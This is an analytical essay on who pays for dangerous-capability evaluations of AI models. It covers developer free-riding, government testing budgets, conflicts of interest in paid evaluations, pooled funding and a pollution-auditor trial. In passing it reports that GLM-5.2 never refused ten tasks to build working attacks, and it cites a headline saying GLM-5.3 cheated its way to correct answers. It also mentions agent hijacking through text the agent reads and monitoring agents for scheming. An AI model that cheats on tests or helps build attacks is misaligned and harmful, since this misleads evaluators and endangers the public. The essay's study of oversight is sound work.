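A swimming club can get people to pay by excluding those who don't, because they want to swim. This may not work for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a bad result can delay a release, so a developer may not want to be tested at all. Suppose a test is worth $1 million to a developer but has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would force a delay costing $50 million. The expected cost of the delay is $5 million, so the developer would refuse the test even if it were free, and the threat of exclusion would give it no reason to pay.

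The developer's choice changes if customers would withdraw, say, $10 million of business from an untested model. It would then rather pay the $2.4 million fee and risk the delay, at a total expected cost of $6.4 million net of the private benefit. A law that made testing a condition of release would have a similar effect. Without such a requirement or reward, the evaluator has little leverage over the developers it most needs to test.

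A developer's incentive to test also depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. Suppose that releasing the dangerous model would cost the developer $80 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that a delay would prevent this. The test then cuts its expected loss from $8 million to $5 million, so even a purely selfish developer would want it. Developers have the strongest reason to avoid a test when most of the harm would fall on other people, which is also when the public has the most to gain from it.

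Some developers support outside testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give more money and support to the US government's testing center. Microsoft describes its agreements with the US and British institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. These companies may value the expertise, the public's trust or the chance to find problems early. But their support for government testing does not show that they would pay for it, since taxpayers pay most of the cost.

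### What developers actually do

A developer free-rides on a test only if it pays nothing and benefits enough that it could reasonably have paid a share. Most of the evidence establishes only part of this.

Refusing access is the most visible way of not cooperating. In 2024 a committee of British members of Parliament found that the country's institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused. Such a developer withholds its model rather than money, and it may have run good tests of its own. The institute has nonetheless tested more than 30 leading models since then, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

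It can be hard to sort companies into those that accept testing and those that don't. For example, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai therefore accepted some outside testing, though it chose the testers.

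Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, relying on a suite that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench is public, and its makers presumably wanted people to use it. Using it harms nobody unless the developer also trains on the tasks.

For its previous model, Z.ai left more of the testing to others. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through text it reads. CAISI tested all three, partly with private suites. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Z.ai could read these findings for free.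 Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, over ten times CAISI's annual budget, so it could probably have afforded such tests.

The center also used a private suite to check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The center judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Buyers benefit from that correction without paying for PortBench, though Z.ai might not have wanted it made. But the center also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which is valuable publicity for Z.ai.

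CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's open weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. It also had no way to make Z.ai pay. A threat not to test the model unless Z.ai paid would not have been credible, because the US government wanted the results for its own purposes. The government is an example of Olson's large beneficiary.

### Duplicate tests

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each run their own dangerous-capability evaluations and set their own thresholds. Nobody free-rides when each company builds its own suite, but much of the spending may be unnecessary because the tests overlap, as in the earlier example of five similar virology tests.

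Developers have reasons to pay for their own suites. Sharing tasks with a rival increases the chance of a leak, and an in-house team can test early versions of a model that the company would not show to outsiders. An in-house suite also lets the developer learn about a danger and control who else finds out. A developer that would refuse an outside test because it fears a forced delay might still build its own suite. Some of the duplication may therefore come from developers' wish to keep control, but outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing what the private suites contain.

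Outside evaluators also duplicate work. At least four organizations had tested GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and published their findings by the end of October 2026. CAISI released its assessment on September 17, and Anthropic published its own on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered tests by the security firm Irregular, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment on October 30.

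If all four teams wrote new tasks, they probably paid for much of the same work several times. If they mostly ran existing tasks, they duplicated only the runs, which are often cheaper. Some repetition is useful, because similar conclusions from four teams using different methods are stronger evidence than one team's conclusions. Readers had particular reason to want a second opinion on Anthropic's evaluation, because Anthropic had a commercial motive for examining a rival's model.

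### What governments spend and publish

The benefits of AI safety cross borders, so a country can gain from a test that another government pays for. The largest known difference in spending is between Britain and the US. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Britain announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. The new money may cover several years, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

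Figures for smaller institutes are less reliable. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned overview, lists budgets for the institutes in Canada and Singapore and the staff size of Japan's. Its budget figure for South Korea's institute, 10 to 20 million won a year for more than 30 staff, would not cover one full-time salary and must be wrong. The personal blog hey.paris puts Australia's commitment at A$29.9 million.

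| Country | Reported resources | Example of published work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About $80 million a year, plus the new £120 million | Comparison of open and closed models' cyber capabilities |
| US | Up to $10 million a year | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Paper on what information evaluators should share |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | Paper on testing whole AI systems |
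| Japan | About 23 staff | Assessment of GLM-5.3 |

The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much on its institute, relative to the size of its economy, as the US spends on its center. This is the reverse of what we would expect from Olson's argument. When he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser studied NATO in 1966, they found that larger members tended to devote a larger share of their income to defense.

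One explanation is that the US relies on British work, but there are others. The American figure covers only one office, and other US agencies may pay for tests from their own budgets. Britain may also gain enough expertise and influence from its institute to justify the spending, whatever the US does. American lawmakers disagree about the right amount. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed.

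There is firmer evidence that the United States and Britain each use work the other paid for. CAISI ran ExploitBench with Inspect, free testing software from the British institute. The international guidance that Britain helped write builds on a draft from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This looks more like an informal exchange than one-sided free-riding.

Japan does not depend entirely on foreign results either. Its institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Canadian and Singaporean examples in the table are papers about methods, so those countries may rely more on others for tests of particular models. But their institutes could be running unpublished tests, and good methods are also a contribution.

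Countries with no institute of their own almost certainly benefit from foreign tests too, but that does not show that they are avoiding costs they would otherwise pay. Many could afford only a small contribution, and a government that cannot obtain an unreleased model cannot test it, however much it is willing to spend.

Governments can also stop others from free-riding by keeping results secret. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd sent a letter later that month asking for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). As late as November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

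The halt was only partial, since the center's list of publications at NIST includes assessments of three Chinese models that came out after June. This pattern would fit a policy of publishing results about foreign models and keeping those about American ones inside the government, but none of the officials involved has confirmed such a policy. If that is the policy, the results on American models have changed from a public good into a club good, which allied governments can use only if the US shares them.

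### A club of governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a club of governments in this field. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the US. Britain coordinates it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which runs the British institute.

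The network's main products so far are open to anyone. Members completed a first guide to good practice when they met in Seoul in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as support for outside evaluators. A government that has never joined can read the guide for free, so in terms of the five-developer game, exclusion from the network withholds very little of this benefit. Members may get more from private meetings, but outsiders can't easily judge what those are worth.

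The guide also leaves out much of what dangerous-capability testing requires. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. The guide recommends keeping questions or answers private, but it does not create a shared pool of private tasks. A club that shared such tasks could save its members far more money than one that shared advice.

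Members have not settled how much to share. In February 2026 they agreed on principles about reproducibility and transparency, but MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) notes that they planned to discuss further what information evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, except for material that could help an attacker or contaminate a test. The exceptions include datasets about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. These datasets cost the most to duplicate, and a club would have the most reason to share them.

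Two members, the British and American institutes, have already tested a model together. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using both public and private benchmarks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Either government would have had to do more work to produce the same results alone.

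Two governments can protect secrets more easily than ten. At the 5% risk per member used earlier, a pair would have a 90% chance of keeping the tasks secret for a year, compared with 60% for the whole network. Real governments differ in how well they protect secrets, so some may trust a few partners with tasks they would not give to every member.

Classification restricts sharing further, because a government can give a classified test only to people with security clearances in countries that have agreed to protect its secrets. Of the network's members, only the US, Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might therefore never reach Kenya or Singapore, even if they offered to pay their full share.

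## What goes wrong when the tested company pays?

A developer that pays for a test of its own model can influence what the test covers, how hard the evaluator tries and who learns the result, even if nobody falsifies a score. Its influence depends on what it buys. Owning the tasks gives it far more control than paying a fixed fee for a run. Even a developer that pays nothing can put pressure on an evaluator that needs access to its models.

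Developers support evaluators in four main ways. They commission suites, paying someone to write the tasks. They pay for runs on existing tasks. They buy other things from the same organization, such as training data or advice. And they give evaluators free use of their models, which may save the evaluator a lot of money at little cost to the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, organizations that assess AI models generally rely on a mixture of donations and payments from developers.

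### Paying for a run

A developer that pays for a dangerous-capability evaluation usually hopes for a low score, and an evaluator can produce one by doing less work. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with better supporting software. An evaluator that stopped at 5% would have saved money and pleased its client without lying. Pleasing the client is riskier in a mathematics test, because the developer wants a high score and the evaluator might have to mark wrong answers as right to produce one.

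The evaluator may want a favorable result even if the contract doesn't reward one. Suppose it earns a profit of $100,000 per test and hopes to run eight more for the same developer. If an honest but unwelcome report cuts its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, it loses an expected $320,000 in future profit, over three times its profit on the current test. An evaluator with many clients can bear that loss more easily. But few companies develop leading models, so one client may provide much of an evaluator's income.

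An evaluator could also lose business if it became known for leniency and regulators and customers stopped believing its reports. That risk does less to discourage leniency when the suite is private, because readers can't see the tasks or transcripts. They can't easily tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the evaluator didn't try hard enough to draw out what it can do.

The developer often chooses the tester as well. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by developers and by outside assessors the developers picked. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes have tested open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. But an evaluator that needs a developer's contract must be acceptable to that developer, unless a central body assigns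 the work.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, is the best-documented case of a developer commissioning a suite. It does not test for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could commission a virology suite on the same terms. Epoch set out those terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after contributors and other researchers raised concerns.

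The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It had access to the problem statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. For those, it would receive only the statements, so that Epoch could test models against answers no developer had.

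Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore faced a test that OpenAI could read and they could not.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model the following month. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but still did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. The agreement did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many did not know.

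Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It did not promise to stop taking developers' money, and OpenAI also commissioned an expansion of FrontierMath with harder problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch can use the holdout set to check, but only roughly. Suppose a model can solve 40% of problems of this kind. By chance alone, its score would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points on 50 held-out problems and about 3 on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 15 points before Epoch could be reasonably confident that the gap was not luck. A smaller advantage could still change which company's model appears to lead.

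OpenAI's access to the 50 statements weakens the check further, because a developer with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train its model on similar ones. A holdout set that the developer never sees would give better protection, as would a contract under which the evaluator owns the tasks. But a developer might pay less under such a contract if it couldn't use the tasks to guide its own research.

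### Influence over what a test measures

Whoever pays for a suite may also have a say in which abilities it covers. Esposito and Zhang add this possibility to their model of benchmarks. Each task j starts with a weight ω_j⁰ in the overall score. If company i puts effort ℓ_i into influencing the test's design, the weight becomes

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λ × ℓ_i × a_ij

Here a_ij indicates whether the task favors that company's model, and λ measures how easily companies can sway the design. The company receives a reward R(s) for a score of s, and its effort ℓ_i costs κ(ℓ_i). It does best to increase its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Esposito and Zhang show that the benefit of extra effort rises with λ and with R′(s), the value to the company of a slightly better score.

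Suppose a model scores 80 on coding and 50 on chemistry. Each percentage point of weight that moves from chemistry to coding raises its overall score by 0.3 points. Lobbying to move x percentage points costs the company $50,000 × x². If one point of score is worth $100,000, the company gains most by moving 0.3 percentage points of weight. If a point is worth $1 million, the best shift is 3 percentage points, so in this example the distortion grows in proportion to the value of a point.

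Companies rarely get to adjust scoring weights openly. Esposito and Zhang expect more influence to come through the choice of tasks, including which dangers the suite leaves out and when its designers retire tasks that make a product look bad. A developer that wanted its model to seem harmless could pay for a rigorous virology suite but no chemistry tests, and every published score would still be accurate.

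The result is theoretical, and λ is unknown for real evaluators. But it suggests that a law barring the release of models above some threshold, by raising R′(s), gives developers more reason to influence the tests the law relies on. Outsiders can use published design documents to notice missing subjects, but not to tell whether the designers chose easy tasks within a subject.

### Evaluators that also sell training data

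A developer can also gain influence by buying other services from its evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit would have endangered both payments. Andersen's consultants had also helped design some of the work that its auditors then judged.

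Scale AI has a similar dual role. It supplies data that developers use to train their models, and it ranks models on private tests through its SEAL leaderboards. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement to evaluate models for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and argued that outside testing spares governments the expense of building their own facilities. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale.

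Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that a company that both sells training data and tests models has an incentive to design tests that suit its customers' models. They also describe two ways it could favor customers by accident. Its training exercises may resemble its test questions, and if the same people write the training answers and grade the test answers, they may reward models for sharing their tastes.

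Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Mistral model, one on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better. The published counts cover 803 comparisons:

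| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

Each judge's count for the model trained on its own answers was higher than the other judge's. Bansal and Maini define self-bias as the difference between the two judges' counts for a model, divided by their sum. For Claude this is (489 − 396)/(489 + 396), or about 10.5%. For GPT-4o it is (407 − 314)/(407 + 314), or about 12.9%. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers fell 44 points on the Elo scale used in chess when Claude replaced GPT-4o as judge.

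Bansal and Maini suggest that the two percentages may differ because the judges work differently. But both percentages come from the same difference of 93, since every comparison that one model wins, the other loses, and only the denominators differ. The experiment therefore found a single disagreement between the judges, affecting about 12% of comparisons, and it cannot show which judge caused it. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was almost fair and Claude favored the model trained on its own answers. If that model deserved to win 61% of the time, Claude was fair and GPT-4o was biased.

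The experiment's larger limitation is that it used language models instead of human annotators, whose preferences may be weaker or more varied. Real developers also combine data from many sources, which would dilute any one supplier's style. But the experiment also assumed that both companies acted in good faith and kept test questions out of the training data, so it left out the most harmful conflicts.

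Style matters less for many dangerous-capability evaluations, because a grader with an answer key can mark a virology answer right or wrong regardless of its style. For these suites, the greater risk is that the supplier sells practice material close to its hidden tasks. The customer's model would then benefit from training on the test task, even if neither company leaked a question.

### Free access to models

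METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it uses free credits, including the $600,000 worth that an intruder spent. Access to an unreleased model matters even more, because an evaluator can't buy it elsewhere if the developer refuses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that evaluators may therefore feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to the next model. This is similar to the example of the eight future contracts, except that the evaluator risks losing access instead of profit. An evaluator that depends on donations may need access just as much, since donors want to support work on the latest models.

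In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish between designing an evaluation and controlling the resources it needs. They consider a charitable grant to be under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a company's credits to be only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. In the 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa that they assessed, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent.

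That finding rests on public documents and the researchers' judgments about each project, and most projects did not test for dangerous capabilities. But the distinction shows why refusing fees is not enough to make an evaluator independent. A developer that gives an evaluator free access may have more power over it than one that pays a fixed fee under a contract guaranteeing access.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

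Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds, faced the same choice. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to copy the rating books without paying. Issuers could not avoid the fee so easily, because they needed ratings for their own bonds.

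In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap between the two switches as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds would not explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

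S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers it had a stronger motive to please, because they were likely to pay high fees or had weaker credit. This pattern suggests that the ratings didn't rise simply because paying issuers gave S&P better information about themselves. It is the best evidence available that payment by the rated party makes ratings more favorable, though it comes from two agencies and one type of bond in the 1970s.

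The bias could be smaller in AI evaluations than in bond ratings, because grading against an answer key leaves less room for judgment than forming an overall opinion of a bond. But it could also be larger, because errors are harder to discover. Investors eventually find out whether a bond has defaulted, but if an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it for one, and perhaps not even then.

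### The case for letting developers pay

One large practical advantage of charging developers is that the funding grows with the industry. If every new model brings a fee, the money for testing rises with the number of models. Government budgets and charitable grants are not tied to that number. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes donations as too small and unpredictable to support evaluation on the scale required.

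It also seems fair to charge the companies that create the risk and profit from the models. If developers pay, testing becomes part of the cost of producing AI, and their customers and shareholders bear it instead of taxpayers. Developers can afford it. The illustrative first-year budget of $230,000 per model is about 0.2% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and it would be a smaller share of larger developers' revenue.

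Developers bring knowledge as well as money. They know how to get the best performance from their own models, and OpenAI contributed technical expertise to FrontierMath. Without a sponsor, Epoch might have built a much smaller benchmark or none. Researchers can use FrontierMath to compare models from many companies. A test with a sponsor that has a stake in the results can still be informative if readers know who the sponsor is and what it can see.

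The first two arguments support taking developers' money, but not letting a developer choose its evaluator, own the tasks or decide what the evaluator publishes. Developers' expertise is a better reason to involve them in the design, but it is also the hardest benefit to get without giving them influence. An evaluator could take their advice on how to run a model and still select the tasks itself.

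### Do the proposed safeguards work?

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and SecureBio, has written a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard says evaluators should have adequate access, computing power and time, and should control the scope, methods and presentation of their work. Its conflict-of-interest rules, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticizes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, bar the developer under test from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts, including some ownership stakes and whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

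AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. These evaluators must not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings, or have other significant commercial business with leading developers. They must also keep full editorial control and not be owned or governed by those developers.

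A ban on contingent pay would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. It would not help the evaluator that risks $320,000 in future profits, because its fee for the current test is the same whatever it finds. The ban on other business is more effective against the problem it targets. It would have ruled out Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron, and it would keep a major supplier of training data from acting as an embedded evaluator for its customers. But its effect depends largely on what counts as "significant".

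The rules would have made less difference to FrontierMath. Disclosure at the start would have told contributors and readers about OpenAI's role. But OpenAI did not need to control Epoch to own the problems and read most of the solutions, and nothing in Epoch's account suggests that its pay depended on the scores. A safeguard for private suites would also need to cover who owns the tasks and who can see them.

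Bak-Coleman also finds a gap in the employment question, which asks only about staff who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation and so misses people who have just left one or hope to join one. One person on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded that no evaluator worked there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job discussions, which suggests that METR revealed more than the question required.

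AEF-1's rule on control covers the developer under test but not its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not bar Goodfire from the assignment. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

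Other fields set stricter rules. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations require partial recusal from experts on their guideline panels who have ties to a company with a stake in a product. These experts may discuss the product but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

An evaluator could adopt a similar rule by letting a former OpenAI employee explain how to run OpenAI's models while others choose the tasks and write the conclusions. Full recusal of everyone who had worked for or advised a developer in the past four years might remove many of the people best able to test leading models. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that outside organizations and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of those models.

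Disclosure is easier, and *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that covers conflicts of interest and how evaluators earn their money. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers have to adjust for it themselves. A regulator that knows the developer paid for a test still can't tell whether the true score is 5% or 71%.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests changing evaluators periodically to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture. An evaluator that knows it must give up a client after a fixed number of tests has less to lose by reporting a danger in the last one. But if the suite is private, the departing evaluator takes its tasks with it. Its successor must either build a new suite, which could cost more than $2 million, or receive the old one and become another possible source of leaks.

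## Can companies pay jointly, or can buyers and insurers pay?

Companies can pay jointly through a pooled fund. If the fund is independent, a developer no longer chooses or pays the evaluator that tests its model. A levy of 0.05% on the capital spending of four large technology companies would raise about $360 million a year, far more than the industry has given voluntarily. Business buyers and insurers can pay too, but they have reason to pay mainly for tests of risks that could cause them losses, and other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

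### How a pooled fund works

Under joint payment, companies would pay into a fund according to a formula, and the fund would pick each evaluator, set the fee and pay it. Developers currently make most of these choices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a practice in which developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them.

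Under a pool, an evaluator that reports an unwelcome result does not lose its next contract, because the fund awards it. The fund could also own the tasks, so no developer would have the privileged access that OpenAI had to FrontierMath. And it could replace several developers' overlapping suites with one.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out a detailed version in Tech Policy Press in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would accept only evaluators with good internal security and a record of finding flaws, and would rotate those that work with a single company. Evaluators could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. These protections matter because each developer would still control access to its own models.

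### What a 0.05% contribution would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare it with what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

Spending has since grown a great deal. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the October forecasts of four companies for the whole of 2026, which give these contributions:

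| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 ($ billion) | Contribution at 0.05% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 110 |
| Google | 195–205 | 97.5–102.5 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 85 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 67.5–72.5 |
| **Total** | **720–740** | **360–370** |

The total is more than four times the British institute's annual budget and would pay for the first year of over 150 suites like the $2.3 million one in the illustrative budget. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so the fund would probably run out of qualified evaluators to hire before it spent all its money.

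But these figures are too high for the formula as written, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 65%, and much of the cloud equipment serves customers who use it for something other than general-purpose AI. Even if only a third of the four companies' spending counted, the fund would receive about $120 million a year.

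The formula also misses developers that rent their computers, because rent is an operating expense. The companies that built the data centers would pay when they built them, but Anthropic would owe nothing on its rent. If the fund charged 0.05% of computing costs instead, Anthropic would owe about $4.5 million for the first half of the year, based on the bill reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is small next to Meta's contribution, but it would grow. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $895.4 billion of future computing. A fund that charged both owners and renters would need a rule to avoid collecting twice on the same machines.

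### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

The closest thing to such a pool is much smaller. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum's four founding members and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have put over $10 million into a joint fund since October 2023. Under the 0.05% formula, Microsoft alone would owe $10 million about every six weeks.

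The fund's first grants, in 2024, went to researchers working on new ways to test leading models, including benchmarks and red-teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money was only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so it could not pay for tests before release. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a second round of 11 grants, made in December 2025 and worth just over $5 million. Judging by their titles, seven of the projects concern testing. SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois received money to assess the cyberattack risks of agents that operate computers. The other four projects include a method for detecting biological threats and software that watches agents for signs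 of scheming.

The average grant in that round was a little over $450,000, about a fifth of the first-year cost of the illustrative suite. Grants of this size can fund new tasks, but they do not cover testing each new model as it appears or replacing worn-out tasks. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then. Koivula and Tlaie had cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management. There is no sign that the companies have misused their control, but a fund that chose evaluators for their models would need a separate manager.

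### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence that such an arrangement changes what evaluators report comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

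The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit would have cost.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
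- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules cut such false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

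The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, so other plants had little reason to change, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could simply keep the higher fee. Without assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, because that would win it the next client.

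The trial does not show that polluters would pay into a pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees paid by the plants. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the state had still not started the on-site rechecks, so the system in use lacked a part that may have been essential. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the reform but kept their own rules. Unlike Gujarat, neither had a system of outside auditors to build on.

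### Which parts would work for AI?

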